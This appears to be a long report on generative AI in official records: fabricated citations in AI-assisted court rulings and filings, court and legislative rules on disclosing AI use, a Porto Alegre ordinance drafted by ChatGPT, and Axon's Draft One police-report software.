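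The panel gave the next judge ten pages of instructions on how to read House Bill 1193 but did not decide whether the law is constitutional. It rejected the plaintiffs' fear that the law would ban lessons on civil rights or the Ku Klux Klan. The law did not come back into force immediately. The plaintiffs had several weeks to ask for a rehearing, and one of their lawyers said the law would take effect seven days after that deadline passed or the court denied the request, according to ABC News' *Mississippi DEI ban can go into full effect after Fifth Circuit reversal* (2026).

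The panel imposed no sanction on Wingate. On 22 October 2025, the day after he wrote his letter, another judge in the same district barred a man who was representing himself from filing new lawsuits without permission, partly because his briefs contained invented citations, according to Ropes & Gray. That man had a long history of abusing the courts, so the two cases are not equivalent. Still, having one case reassigned is a mild consequence for a federal judge with lifetime tenure. The plaintiffs, who had no part in the errors, lost their injunction and must now persuade a new judge.

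The Fifth Circuit had an easier task than the appeal chamber in Esquel because it did not need to work out which words came from a machine. It could point to false statements, and it relied on Wingate's own account of their origin. If the clerk had made up the plaintiffs and the declarations without AI, the court would have had much the same grounds for taking the case away from Wingate.

### An intern in New Jersey and a lawyer in Georgia

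Judge Neals withdrew his *CorMedix* opinion on 23 July 2025, the same day that Wingate's chambers replaced the restraining order. Investors had sued directors and officers of CorMedix, a drug company, for allegedly misleading them while the company sought approval for a treatment for catheter-related infections. On 30 June Neals had refused to dismiss the suit. According to Grassley's (2025) summary of the complaint from the company's lawyers, the opinion attributed statements to the defendants that they said they had never made, attributed quotations to court decisions that do not contain them, and misstated the outcomes of other cases.

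The lawyers did not need to mention AI in their letter to the court, and did not, because a court has to correct a false quotation whatever its source. Neals issued a corrected opinion in late August and again refused to dismiss the suit, according to Law360's *Grassley Probes Judges' Possible AI Use In Faulty Rulings*. He revealed the intern's unauthorised use of ChatGPT only after Grassley wrote to him. In his reply he called the release of the opinion "human error", much as Wingate did.

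In *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025), a Georgia divorce case, the false citations seem to have come from outside the judge's chambers. A woman asked a trial judge to reopen her divorce, arguing that her husband had not properly notified her of the proceedings. The judge refused in an order that cited two nonexistent cases. The Georgia Court of Appeals noted that the husband's lawyer appeared to have drafted the order. Judges often ask the winning side to draft orders, as the trial judge did in *Anderson*. When the wife appealed and pointed out the fake cases, the same lawyer filed a brief in which 11 of the 15 citations were invented or irrelevant. The brief cited one of the invented cases to support a request that the wife pay the husband's legal fees.

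The appeals court vacated the order, sent the case back and imposed a $2,500 penalty on the lawyer. It thought the filings looked like the work of generative AI but did not establish this. The trial judge received no penalty, although the judge had made the lawyer's draft a binding record by signing it.

A ban on AI in chambers would not have helped in Georgia, where the judge and staff may never have used an AI tool, and the ban in New Jersey failed. A disclosure rule has a similar weakness, since an intern who breaks a ban is unlikely to admit it, and a judge who signs a lawyer's draft may have nothing to disclose. Looking up every case before signing would have exposed the fake citations in Georgia and Mississippi, and comparing the quotations with their sources would have caught the misquotations in New Jersey. Neither check requires the judge to know who wrote the draft.

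### What judges must disclose and keep

Grassley's inquiry got two judges to admit that their chambers had used AI, but it created no rule for anyone else. He also asked both judges to restore their original rulings to the docket, and Wingate declined. Grassley later pressed the courts to regulate AI formally. "Apparently, some judges think accountability runs only one way," he said, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley calls on the federal judiciary to formally regulate AI use*.

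A task force of the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts, which supports the federal judiciary, issued interim AI guidance on 31 July 2025, before either judge had confirmed that AI was involved. The guidance consists of "general, non-technical suggestions" that allow "the use of and experimentation with AI tools", as quoted in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley releases judges responses owning up to AI use*. It cautions against delegating core judicial functions, such as deciding cases, to AI. On disclosure, it recommends only that users consider "whether the use of AI should be disclosed".

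Under suggestions of this kind, a federal judge may draft reasons with AI without telling the parties or keeping the AI's draft. The guidance would not clearly have ruled out the use of Perplexity by Wingate's clerk, as long as somebody checked the result. Individual judges can be stricter. Neals now has a written policy that forbids his clerks and interns to use AI when drafting opinions or orders, and he has several levels of review. Wingate did not announce a ban, but his new checks apply to every draft, whether or not anyone used AI. Neither judge promised to tell readers when a future ruling contains AI-drafted text.

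Quebec's courts adopted guidelines on AI in 2026, after the press reported on a judgment that cited fake cases. In Mississippi and New Jersey, people outside the court also found the errors before the court dealt with them.

Requiring courts to leave superseded orders on the docket, clearly labelled, would fix the problem that the Fifth Circuit avoided by luck. It would take almost no effort, because the court already has the file. But it would preserve only what a court has issued, and courts do not put an AI tool's drafts on the docket. The public saw an early AI-assisted draft in Mississippi only because someone posted it by mistake.

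## Rules on disclosing AI use in court filings

Lawyers' filings have attracted far more AI rules than judges' rulings have, partly because a lawyer caused the first well-known scandal. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a New York lawyer suing an airline asked ChatGPT for precedents and filed a brief citing at least six cases that did not exist. When the court could not find them, he filed copies of the decisions, which were also fake. Judge Castel fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000 and ordered letters to the real judges whom the fake opinions named as their authors, as Paykin (2026) recounts in *Is This AI Rule Necessary?*

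While that case was pending, Brantley Starr, a federal judge in Texas, issued a standing order, a judge's own rule for every case in his court. It required lawyers to certify either that they had not used generative AI or that a person had checked whatever it wrote. By February 2024, about 16% of federal district and magistrate judges had issued some kind of AI order, according to Law360 figures that Paykin cites. He says most judges have since withdrawn or narrowed these orders or let them lapse, though he gives no count.

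Most later rules either require filers to disclose that they used AI, require them to certify that someone checked its output, or only hold them to their existing duties of honesty and accuracy.

### Rules that require disclosure

Canada's Federal Court, which hears mostly immigration cases, has required declarations of AI use since December 2023. Barry Sookman, a Canadian technology lawyer, immediately objected that the duty was "overly broad" and could discourage the use of new legal tools (Sookman, 2023). The court clarified the duty in May 2024. *The Use of Artificial Intelligence in Court Proceedings* (Federal Court, 2024) requires a declaration if AI directly provided content in the document, in a role that "resembles that of a co-author". No declaration is needed if AI only suggested changes to a person's own text and the person decided which ones to make by hand. The declaration goes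 in the first paragraph. The court's sample wording is that AI "was used to generate content in this document at paragraphs 20-30".

In a video that the court posted on YouTube, Justice Alan Diner explained when filers must declare AI use. He told them to ask whether AI was doing work that they would once have done themselves or given to a junior colleague. Schmitz (2024) reported in *Fed. Ct. judges take to YouTube to address bar’s & litigants’ non-disclosure* that lawyers who ask AI for the leading cases must declare it, even after confirming that every case exists, but need not declare using a grammar checker.

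The notice sets no penalty, so judges have had to decide on penalties themselves. In *Hussein v Canada* (2025), an immigration lawyer cited two fake cases and did not admit relying on AI until the court had issued four directions. The associate judge said this amounted to "an attempt to mislead the Court" and ordered him to pay $100 in costs personally, according to Bennett Jones' *Update Requirements and Guidelines From Canadian Regulators*.

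California has enacted a disclosure duty in Senate Bill 574. The bill began in 2025 as a housing measure and was amended in January 2026 to add its AI provisions, according to ComplexDiscovery's *California lawmakers have days to decide whether to put personal citation verification into statute*. The Assembly passed it 75–0 on 31 August, the last possible day, as Farella Braun + Martel's *SB 574 Advances* (2026) reported. Governor Newsom signed it on 30 September, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

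As signed, *SB 574* (GovBuddy, 2026) requires attorneys who use generative AI in legal practice to disclose this "to the court for all documents submitted to the court". It does not specify where the disclosure goes or whether it must identify the AI-written passages. A separate provision bars any citation that a responsible attorney "has not personally verified", whether or not it came from AI. Judges can punish a breach of the citation rule through an existing procedure, which gives the filer 21 days to withdraw or correct the document. The disclosure duty has no penalty of its own, but it is part of the code that regulates attorneys, so the State Bar would probably enforce it.

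New York's Assembly Bill 8546 would require anyone who used generative AI to help draft a court paper to attach a separate affidavit, or sworn statement, disclosing this and certifying "that a human being has reviewed the source material" and verified the AI's content. Paykin, who chairs the state bar association's technology committee, points out that the bill contains no penalty. A lawyer who knowingly swears a false affidavit risks a perjury charge, but one who omits the affidavit does not. The bill was still in the Assembly's Judiciary Committee in June 2026 (New York State Senate, *Assembly Bill A8546*, 2025). A companion bill had reached the Senate's calendar in April after a 19–0 vote (FastDemocracy, *Relates to requiring disclosure of use of generative artificial intelligence*, 2026).

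### Rules that require a certificate

In November 2023, the Fifth Circuit's *Notice of Proposed Amendment to 5th Cir. R. 32.3* proposed that everyone filing a brief tick one of two boxes. Filers would certify either that "no generative artificial intelligence program was used in the drafting of this document" or that they had used AI and all the text it generated had been "reviewed for accuracy and approved by a human". The court could strike the document and sanction the signer for a material misrepresentation. Filers would have had to disclose that they had used AI, but not identify the passages it wrote.

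Some lawyers thought this was too weak. In the public comments that the Fifth Circuit (2024) released, Alan Goldstein complained that "a human" need not be a lawyer. Gary Sasso, whose firm had banned generative AI from its legal work, raised a more serious problem. A junior lawyer could confirm every citation in an AI-written brief, and honestly certify the brief as accurate, without discovering the adverse cases or better arguments that it left out.

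Judge Xavier Rodriguez and Maura Grossman, a professor at the University of Waterloo, proposed removing AI from the certificate. Every filer would instead certify that someone had checked the citations and legal analysis, regardless of who or what wrote them. Similarly, Ontario now requires each factum (written argument) to include a certificate that its authorities are authentic, whether or not AI was used, according to Macintosh Zheng (2026) in *How 249 Canadian courts and tribunals are addressing AI use*. The Ontario Land Tribunal also requires filers to disclose AI-generated content. Its declaration names the person who did the checking, as the Ontario Bar Association explains, so it is clear who is responsible if the check was inadequate.

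### Relying on existing duties

The Fifth Circuit abandoned its proposed AI certificate in June 2024. In its *Court Decision on Proposed Rule*, the court reminded lawyers that they already had to check their filings for truthfulness and accuracy, and added that "'I used AI' will not be an excuse for an otherwise sanctionable offense."

In a case decided in February 2026, Heather Hersh, a lawyer appealing against sanctions on a colleague, had filed a brief with 16 fabricated quotations and five other serious misstatements. When the court asked for an explanation, she blamed "publicly available versions of the cases" and did not mention AI. She admitted using it only when the judges asked her directly, and then said it had just helped to organise her arguments and break up long paragraphs. Chief Judge Elrod (2026), in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, concluded that AI had drafted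 much or all of the brief and that Hersh had not verified it. The court ordered her to pay $2,500, partly because she had been evasive.

The court asked about AI only because the quotations were false. If they had been accurate, Hersh would have had no duty to mention it. In an August 2026 case about citizenship, the same court found a misquotation and other bad citations in a brief and did not mention AI, according to ComplexDiscovery. The court held that the clients had forfeited some of their claims because of the poor briefing.

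New York's courts also rely on existing duties. The New York State Unified Court System's *Administrative Order of the Chief Administrative Judge of the Courts* (2026) applied a new rule, Part 161, to civil and criminal cases from 1 June. The rule allows filers to use AI. Under the policy in *Part 161. Use of Artificial Intelligence Technology*, lawyers and parties "should not be required, upon submitting papers, to disclose" that they used it. They must still make sure that nothing in the document is fabricated, and judges can punish them under older rules against frivolous filings. In January 2026, a New York appeals court used those older rules to sanction a lawyer and his client over 23 invented cases. If the legislature passes Assembly Bill 8546, a statute will require New York lawyers to disclose AI use, contrary to the courts' policy.

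### The same brief under each rule

Suppose a lawyer writes a brief, asks an AI assistant to shorten it, and pastes several rewritten paragraphs into her document. She might check them carefully and file an accurate brief. Or the assistant might turn her paraphrase of a real case into a quotation that does not appear in the case, and she might miss the change.

| Rule | What she must file | If the brief is accurate but she leaves this out | If she files this but misses the false quotation |
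|---|---|---|---|
| Canadian Federal Court | A declaration in the first paragraph, covering paragraphs 12–18 | She has broken the rule and may have to pay costs | She is still responsible for the error |
| California's SB 574 | A disclosure of AI use, in no set form | She has broken a professional duty with no penalty of its own | She may face sanctions if she did not personally verify the citation |
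| New York's A.8546 (not enacted) | An affidavit disclosing AI use and certifying a check | She has broken the rule, but the bill has no penalty | She may face sanctions under older rules, and a perjury charge if she knew the affidavit was false |
| Fifth Circuit's proposal (abandoned) | A certificate with the second box ticked | Her certificate is incomplete | The court may strike the brief and sanction her |
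| Existing duties only | Nothing extra | She has done nothing wrong | She may face sanctions, as Hersh did |

In Canada, she would not have had to make a declaration if the assistant had listed possible cuts and she had made them by hand, even if the finished brief were identical. Under the Fifth Circuit's wording, she did review the text, but the judges would have had to decide whether doing so carelessly made her certificate a material misrepresentation.

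In all five rows, she can get into trouble for the false quotation. The rules differ much more when the brief is accurate, because then the only issue is whether the court and her opponent should know that AI helped.

### How many filers declare AI use

Almost nobody makes the Canadian declaration. The Federal Court had received two by November 2024. Its chief justice, Paul Crampton, counted "only three or four" among almost 28,000 filings in all of 2024, according to National Magazine's *‘If you're going to be using AI, we want to know’*. Nobody knows how many filings should have included one, but if AI co-wrote 1% of all filings, the court should have received about 280 declarations, and compliance was below 2%.

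Crampton said that filers might not be using AI, might not know about the rule or might be ignoring it. The first explanation is unlikely. He told Schmitz (2025), in *CJ Crampton says Federal Court ‘won’t hesitate’ to impose costs on lawyers*, that more than half the room raise their hands when speakers at legal conferences ask who uses AI. This is rough evidence, because a lawyer who uses AI only to summarise documents for herself doesn't have to declare it. A proper estimate would need statistical methods like those researchers have used to measure AI text in American complaints.

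Undeclared use tends to come to light through mistakes. The Federal Court caught the lawyer in *Hussein* because of his fake citations. Across Canada, courts and tribunals had flagged fictitious citations in 186 decisions by early July 2026, according to Macintosh Zheng. That figure can't be compared directly with the number of declarations, since most of those bodies don't require any. Still, a Federal Court lawyer who uses AI and checks the result runs very little risk by not declaring it, while declaring it invites extra scrutiny. Crampton has threatened larger costs awards and contempt proceedings, but these will mostly affect people whose filings contain errors.

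### Whether disclosure is worth requiring

Supporters of disclosure mainly want to focus checking where it is needed. Crampton said an opponent who knows about AI use can examine the citations closely instead of assuming they are real. Diner hoped opposing lawyers would do most of this checking. A declaration that identifies paragraphs 12 to 18 as AI-drafted would help a lawyer who has only an hour to review a long brief.

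Lawyers who declare AI use are probably also the ones who check its output. If so, the declared briefs may contain fewer errors than the undeclared ones, and an opponent who concentrates on them will be checking the wrong briefs. When lawyers file only three or four declarations a year, an opponent can infer almost nothing from the absence of one.

The Federal Court also defends its rule as fair to people without lawyers. They don't have lawyers' professional duties to the court, so a single rule for everyone avoids placing special AI duties only on them. This argument is weaker where everyone who signs a filing already vouches for it. In California, for example, a party without a lawyer certifies that the factual claims have evidentiary support. California's new disclosure duty applies only to attorneys, although people without lawyers submitted most of the American filings known to contain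 AI fabrications, according to a database that Paykin cites.

Disclosure could harm the people it is supposed to treat fairly. Someone who can't afford a lawyer may rely on AI for the whole document, and disclosing this could lead the judge or the other side to take the document less seriously. Experiments have found that disclosing AI use can reduce readers' trust. The Federal Court promises that a declaration "in and of itself, will not attract an adverse inference", and Macintosh Zheng recommends the same promise to other courts, because filers may otherwise stay silent. He thinks disclosing AI use should never leave a party worse off than staying silent. The promise is worth making, but a litigant can't check whether a judge has kept it, and it does not bind the opponent.

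Paykin's main objection is that disclosure rules are redundant. He lists ways New York courts can already punish lawyers for citing fake cases, including fines, professional discipline and triple damages for deceit. He also writes that courts have relied on existing rules in every reported case of AI-related misconduct. *Hussein* is at least a partial exception, because the judge cited the AI notice and held that the lawyer had to declare his use of AI. Existing rules have not stopped fake citations. Elrod, who sanctioned Hersh under those rules, wrote that the problem was "getting worse—not better". She cited a database kept by Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, who had identified 239 American cases involving lawyers by February 2026. But that number would probably have grown under a disclosure rule too, because few people comply with Canada's.

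The definitions that trigger disclosure can also be far too broad. The New York bill defines generative AI to include "any set of techniques, including machine learning, designed to approximate a cognitive task". Paykin argues that this covers grammar suggestions, software that makes scanned pages searchable, and even a phone calendar that proposes meeting times. If lawyers followed the bill literally, they would attach an affidavit to nearly everything they filed, and judges would soon stop reading the affidavits. California's definition is narrower, but it covers any AI system that "can generate" synthetic content, so it might include a grammar checker with a built-in writing assistant.

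Canada's co-author test mostly solves the problem of spelling tools but requires a harder judgment about everything else. Carolyn Elefant, a Maryland lawyer who commented on the Fifth Circuit's proposal, asked whether a lawyer "uses" AI if she accepts its wording and then writes over all but a few words. That question has no clear answer under the co-author test, and the lawyer might not be able to answer it honestly anyway, since few people remember which phrases in their tenth draft came from an AI assistant.

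If the aim is to prevent false content, requiring filers to certify that they have checked every filing, as Ontario does, is better than requiring them to disclose AI use. Nobody has to work out which words came from AI, and people who used it are not singled out. Some filers will sign without checking, but they should be easier to punish because they will have signed a specific false statement.

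Readers also have less need to know the origin of a brief than of most other court documents. A brief is an argument, and a judge can assess it by reading the authorities it cites. A witness statement is supposed to record what the witness remembers, so it matters a great deal if AI supplied some of the content. The Federal Court of Australia's *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence Practice Note (GPN-AI)* (2026) requires parties to disclose AI use in evidence if, for example, AI analysed the information on which a witness relies. For written submissions, the person responsible must confirm that the cited cases exist and support the argument, but has to disclose AI use only if the court asks. Filers should be ready to explain which tool they used, how and why, which would give a lawyer in Hersh's position less excuse for a vague answer.

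The parties are also entitled to a decision that the judge actually made, which suggests that judges have more reason than lawyers to disclose AI drafting. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 574* (2026), the June 2026 version of California's Senate Bill 574 would have required judges to disclose whether anyone who researched or drafted a ruling had relied on generative AI. In July, legislators removed that duty and added the one for lawyers. For judges, the final law only directs the Judicial Council, which makes rules for California's courts, to revisit its standard on their use of AI. That standard says judges should "consider whether to disclose" AI use in content they provide to the public.

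## The Porto Alegre ordinance drafted by ChatGPT and disclosed after the vote

In October 2023, the city council of Porto Alegre, in southern Brazil, passed a law without knowing that ChatGPT had drafted it. The law was short and accurate, and it went through the normal procedure. Legislators routinely vote on texts that other people wrote, and nobody expects a statute to record its sponsor's own reasoning. If undisclosed AI drafting is harmless anywhere, it should be harmless in a law like this one.

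For months, residents had complained to Ramiro Rosário, one of the 36 councillors, about having to pay to replace stolen water meters. In June he asked ChatGPT for a bill to stop the charges. The council approved it unanimously, and it took effect on 23 November. Six days later Rosário announced on social media that a chatbot had written it, as Jeantet and Savarese (2023) reported in *Brazilian city enacts an ordinance secretly written by a surprising new staffer*.

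### What ChatGPT added and what the staff changed

A document on the Porto Alegre City Council's website contains the prompt and shows ChatGPT's draft beside the council drafting staff's version. Rosário's prompt, 49 words in Portuguese, asked for a municipal bill, originating with the council and not the mayor, that would stop the water authority from charging property owners for replacing a stolen meter. ChatGPT, then running the GPT-3.5 model, replied with eight articles and a justification.

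Rosário said that two of its ideas had never crossed his mind, according to The Brasilians' *Porto Alegre Passes Law 100% Written by ChatGPT*, which retells a Washington Post report. One was a 30-day deadline for replacing a stolen meter. The other was to exempt residents from their water bills if the authority missed the deadline. Comparing the prompt with the draft shows more additions:

| Provision | In the prompt | In ChatGPT's draft | In the ordinance |
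|---|---|---|---|
| The authority may not charge for replacing a stolen meter | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The resident must report the theft immediately | No | Yes | Yes |
| The authority must replace the meter within 30 days | No | Yes | Yes |
| If it is late, it may not charge for water while there is no meter | No | Yes | Yes |
| It may charge for the meter if the resident was negligent | No | Yes | Yes |
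| It may issue further rules | No | Yes | No |

The negligence exception deserves more attention than it got, because it weakens the protection Rosário had asked for. The Municipality of Porto Alegre's *Lei Complementar nº 993* (2023) lets the authority charge residents who failed to take "adequate" security measures against theft, but doesn't define those measures. The authority has to prove negligence, but a resident whose meter stood in an open front yard might still have to dispute a charge. The exception may be sensible, but it is a policy choice, and it entered the bill because a language model produced it in response to a request for something else.

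Rosário's office copied the whole reply into the council's filing system on 7 June. The justification broke off mid-sentence because ChatGPT had reached a length limit. Rosário did not notice until the drafting staff told him, according to Global Voices' *A Brazilian municipality has approved a bill written by ChatGPT* (2024). His office then asked ChatGPT for a complete version.

Jeantet and Savarese of the Associated Press wrote that Rosário presented the proposal "without making a single change". He made none himself, but the drafting staff edited ChatGPT's text before the council voted on it. They folded the eight articles into a single new article of a 1987 law on water services and deleted the power to issue further rules. They also changed "property owner" to "user of the service", which presumably helps tenants who pay their own water bills. The justification was left almost untouched,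 and it appears above Rosário's name in the bill that Rosário (2023) filed as *Projeto de Lei Complementar*.

### The checks that the bill passed

The Porto Alegre City Council's legal office reviewed the bill in July. Its *Parecer Prévio nº 713/23* (2023) found that the city had the power to pass such a law and that a councillor could propose it. The office added, citing three court decisions, that the user is normally responsible for a meter and has a duty to look after it. A law could move that responsibility to the city.

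ChatGPT's justification, by contrast, described the security of the meter as the water authority's responsibility, as if that were already settled. This is the nearest thing to a false statement in the file, though a sympathetic reader could take it as a claim about who ought to be responsible. The ordinance does not depend on it, and the councillors had the legal office's more accurate account before they voted.

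In August the constitution and justice committee cleared the bill by seven votes to none, according to the Porto Alegre City Council's *Parecer CCJ* (2023). Rosário, the committee's vice-president, voted for it. In October he and four other councillors signed the final wording, as the Council's *Redação Final* (2023) records.

These checks worked reasonably well on the text. Staff caught the broken sentence and fixed the form, and lawyers confirmed that the council could pass the bill. But the legal office said it was not assessing whether the bill was good policy, and the committee also kept to legal questions. It was up to the sponsor and the other councillors to judge whether 30 days was a realistic deadline. Rosário had asked the water authority for help and got no reply, according to *The City That's Trying to Replace Politicians With Computers*, a Wall Street Journal report republished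 by To Vima. "Who knows where she got the 30-day thing from!" he told the reporters, speaking of ChatGPT.

### Why Rosário kept quiet

Rosário deliberately kept the bill's origin secret. He told Jeantet and Savarese that the council would certainly never have voted on it if he had disclosed that first. He thought it would be unfair to the public to risk losing a good measure only because AI had written it.

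He also wanted to start a debate about AI in government, and chose a dull subject so that the bill would pass easily. This makes his appeal to fairness less convincing, because he needed the secrecy for the demonstration rather than for the law. By his own estimate, drafting a bill the usual way took about three days. If he feared that colleagues would reject a useful law because of ChatGPT, he could have asked his six staff to write one, and the residents would have lost almost nothing.

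Some colleagues were fascinated when they found out, and others complained about the lack of transparency. Rosário said that some felt duped and accused him of lying. João Bosco Vaz, a councillor from another party, wanted the council to revoke the law. "He should have talked to the other councilors first," he said. The council's president, Hamilton Sossmeier, called it a "dangerous precedent" and worried that more complex laws might follow, though he accepted that nothing had prohibited it. Within a day or so he had changed his mind. He told the Associated Press that he had read more about the subject and that "unfortunately or fortunately, this is going to be a trend".

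### Whether anyone was wronged

Arguably, the lack of disclosure harmed nobody. Every councillor could read the whole one-page bill, and they voted to adopt it. Whether a resident should pay for a stolen meter does not depend on who wrote the proposal. Rosário pointed out that councillors often copy the wording of similar laws from other cities, and he said that ChatGPT "does the same thing in its own way".

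The comparison is imperfect because a councillor who copies another city's law can name the city, and colleagues can ask whether its water company managed to replace meters in 30 days. ChatGPT's deadline has no such track record to check, and Rosário could not tell whether it reflected dozens of real laws or none.

Rosário's colleagues have a modest complaint. Legislators can't investigate every bill, so on minor ones they rely on the sponsor to have thought about the details. The justification described what "we" seek and hope to guarantee, which encouraged them to believe that Rosário had done so. Had they known that the deadline had surprised him too, someone might have asked whether the authority could meet it, though perhaps nobody would have bothered when the stakes were so small. The complaint would be much more serious with a long tax or zoning law, in which members could easily miss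 a provision that the sponsor had never asked for.

A stronger objection is that Rosário withheld the information because he believed it would change what his colleagues did. He could reply that they would have been acting on prejudice, and that a sponsor has no duty to supply irrelevant facts that might put people off. For example, a councillor may reasonably leave out that a rival helped with a bill. But most people would want to know if a water company's lobbyist had drafted it, because the lobbyist has an interest in the result. ChatGPT had no known interest in water meters, but its involvement was relevant because nobody had chosen several of the provisions. A sponsor who had gone through each provision and could defend it would have had much less to disclose.

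The public had a weaker claim to know before the vote, since residents don't vote on ordinances. Their interest is in being able to find out how the city makes its laws. The published ordinance does not mention ChatGPT, so anyone who looks it up will see an ordinary law with the mayor's name at the bottom. But the council's comparison of drafts is now public too, and it gives the exact prompt, the model and most of the edits. Few official records have their origins documented so well. Neither Richeri's judgment in Esquel nor Wingate's order in Mississippi had anything comparable.

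None of this makes the ordinance defective, since it was within the council's powers and the members who passed it could amend or repeal it at any time. Revoking it over its origin, as Vaz proposed, would have punished residents for Rosário's lack of candour. If he did anything wrong, it was in how he treated his colleagues, and it was fairly minor.

### Experiments on disclosure and trust

Rosário was guessing when he said that the bill would have failed if he had disclosed using ChatGPT, but there is good evidence that disclosure would have made people trust him somewhat less. *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (2025), by Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona, describes 13 experiments on how people respond when someone admits to using AI. The more than 5,000 participants included students, legal analysts, hiring managers and investors.

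Trust fell in every experiment. Ober (2025), in *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, gives three of the results. Students trusted a professor 16% less when they learned the professor had used AI for grading. Investors trusted firms 18% less when the firms' advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less. Trust still fell when the person said AI had only proofread the work, or that a human had reviewed the output. Participants who knew AI well and used it often reacted the same way, and a positive view of technology reduced the loss of trust only slightly.

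People lost even more trust when someone else revealed the AI use, for instance after running an AI-text detector. Schilke and Reimann conclude that being upfront "may ultimately be a better policy".

That advice depends on how likely exposure is. Suppose exposure reduces trust twice as much as an admission does. Someone who cares only about being trusted will do better by staying silent whenever the chance of exposure is below one half. The chance is probably far lower than that for someone who uses AI carefully in an official record. The appeal judges in Esquel admitted they would have noticed nothing without the leftover sentence. The experiments thus help explain why so few people make the declaration that Canada's Federal Court requires, even though the researchers draw the opposite practical lesson.

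In a 2026 follow-up, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, Schilke and Reimann looked at why disclosing AI use lowers trust. They analysed written interviews to see what bothers people about AI use, then ran and repeated an experiment with a vignette, a short invented scenario. The results fit a chain of reactions in which disclosure makes a person's way of working seem less typical, the person then seems less committed to the job, the work seems less authentically theirs, and trust drops.

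If this is right, part of the penalty should fade as AI use becomes normal. The worry about commitment may last longer, and it was well founded in Rosário's case, since he filed the bill's justification without noticing that it stopped in mid-sentence. Colleagues who trusted him less after learning how he had prepared the bill would have had real evidence of carelessness. By staying silent, he kept slightly more of their trust than he had earned. A councillor who had checked everything would have faced the same penalty without deserving it, and in that case Rosário's fear of an unfair reaction is a serious argument.

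The experiments are weaker evidence about whether the bill would have failed, because they measured trust in people, not votes on proposals, and the groups the researchers list do not include legislators. The bill also needed only an absolute majority, 19 of 36 members, so with everyone present it could have lost 17 supporters and still passed. Rosário actually predicted that it would never reach a vote. Sossmeier's first reaction makes that believable, though his second makes it less so.

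The experiments also don't settle how colleagues judge someone who stays silent until after a vote and then volunteers the truth. Rosário disclosed ChatGPT's role himself. He seems to have expected praise, and he got some from voters, but the councillors who felt deceived reacted much as if someone else had exposed him.

### Disclosure rules for legislatures

Porto Alegre had no rule requiring Rosário to disclose his use of ChatGPT. In January 2024, Brazil's national congress was considering a general AI bill that listed transparency among its principles, according to Global Voices. A principle that broad would not specify what a councillor should write on a bill, or when. The appeal judges in Esquel had the same difficulty when they tried to derive a duty to disclose from the Chubut directives.

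The Inter-Parliamentary Union, an organisation of national parliaments, advises parliaments to label documents that AI helped to prepare. The advice is not binding, and a member who ignores it breaks no rule unless their parliament's own procedures require labelling. City councils do not belong to the organisation.

Some legislators have voluntarily disclosed their use of AI. Barry Finegold, a Massachusetts state senator, used ChatGPT in early 2023 to help write a bill regulating AI models, and said so in the bill's title. He said ChatGPT got his office about 70% of the way. He told Jeantet and Savarese that he favoured using ChatGPT to write bills "as long as it's clear", and wanted its text watermarked. The bill had not come to a vote by the end of November 2023. This is weak evidence for Rosário's theory, since many bills stall and this one would have regulated a powerful industry.

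A binding rule would have to require disclosure before the vote, because members can't use information that arrives afterwards. The disclosure would fit best in the bill's justification, which the sponsor signs and committees read. A bare statement that the sponsor used AI would probably reduce trust without helping anyone examine the bill. A note that the deadline, the billing exemption and the negligence exception came from ChatGPT would have shown the committee which provisions to examine. The enacted law would not need a label, since by then the council has adopted every word.

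A legislature could also ask sponsors to explain where each substantive provision came from and why they kept it, without asking about AI. This would resemble Ontario's certificate for written arguments, which applies regardless of who or what drafted them. It would catch a clause copied thoughtlessly from another city as well as one from a chatbot, and sponsors would not have to admit to anything that lowers trust in them. It would take more work, and some sponsors would no doubt ask an AI assistant to write the explanations. But it would have required Rosário to explain the 30-day provision before the council voted.

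## Police reports and California's duty to disclose and keep the AI draft

An officer can't make a police report true by signing it, the way Porto Alegre's councillors could make ChatGPT's 30-day deadline law by voting for it. A report that a man picked up a knife is only worth something if somebody saw him do it. Police reports are not binding records, but prosecutors use them to decide what to charge, and judges use them to decide whether the police had good grounds for an arrest. An officer may also reread one months later to prepare to testify at trial.

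Several companies sell software that drafts police reports from recordings of incidents. The best known is Draft One, made by Axon, the largest supplier of body cameras to American police. California requires police to label reports written this way and to keep the AI's first draft.

### From body-camera audio to a signed report

An officer who uses Draft One goes through roughly these steps:

1. The officer's camera uploads its audio over the mobile network, and software transcribes it. Axon's product card promises a draft within five minutes of the end of the incident.
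2. The officer picks one or more transcripts, including any from colleagues' cameras, and chooses how detailed the report should be. The officer can also type or dictate things the microphone missed, such as a smell or the reason for a decision, a feature that Axon (2025) announced in a newsletter.
3. A language model turns this material into a narrative, with blanks in square brackets where the officer may need to add something.
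4. The officer fills in or deletes the blanks and corrects mistakes. The transcript and video are available alongside the draft for comparison.
5. The officer signs an acknowledgement that Draft One generated the report and that they have reviewed it. They then submit the text through Axon's records system or paste it into another one.

According to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, the model in 2025 worked from recorded speech and did not use the video. Speech alone would not show whether a man who said "I'm putting it down" was holding a gun or a phone. The officer would know, but would have to notice that the draft contained a guess.

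### What Draft One kept and deleted

EFF investigated Draft One in July 2025, using public records from police departments and Axon's manuals. It found that the tool stored neither its original draft nor any later version. Once the officer pasted the text elsewhere and closed the window, the draft was gone, and the officer's memory was the only way to tell which words were the AI's and which were the officer's.

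An Axon product manager told a roundtable that "we don't store the original draft and that's by design", because the company did not want to "create more disclosure headaches for our customers". Another Axon employee compared Draft One to a word processor, since nobody expects an officer to save every version of a report while typing it. EFF objected that a Draft One report, unlike a typed draft, has two authors.

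The product manager was probably right that keeping drafts would cause headaches. If a draft differs from the final report on an important fact, the defence will want to see it, and prosecutors may have to hand it over. The accused would want the draft kept for the same reason.

Draft One kept logs, but they recorded only basic actions, such as an officer generating a draft or signing the acknowledgement. Some departments could not list their AI-drafted reports. Police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF that the reports "are not searchable". The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, put a disclosure at the bottom of each report, so it could search for the words "draft one" and find more than 3,000 reports from about four months. Axon, which had better information than its customers, exported a list from its internal records when a Colorado department struggled to answer a journalist's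 request.

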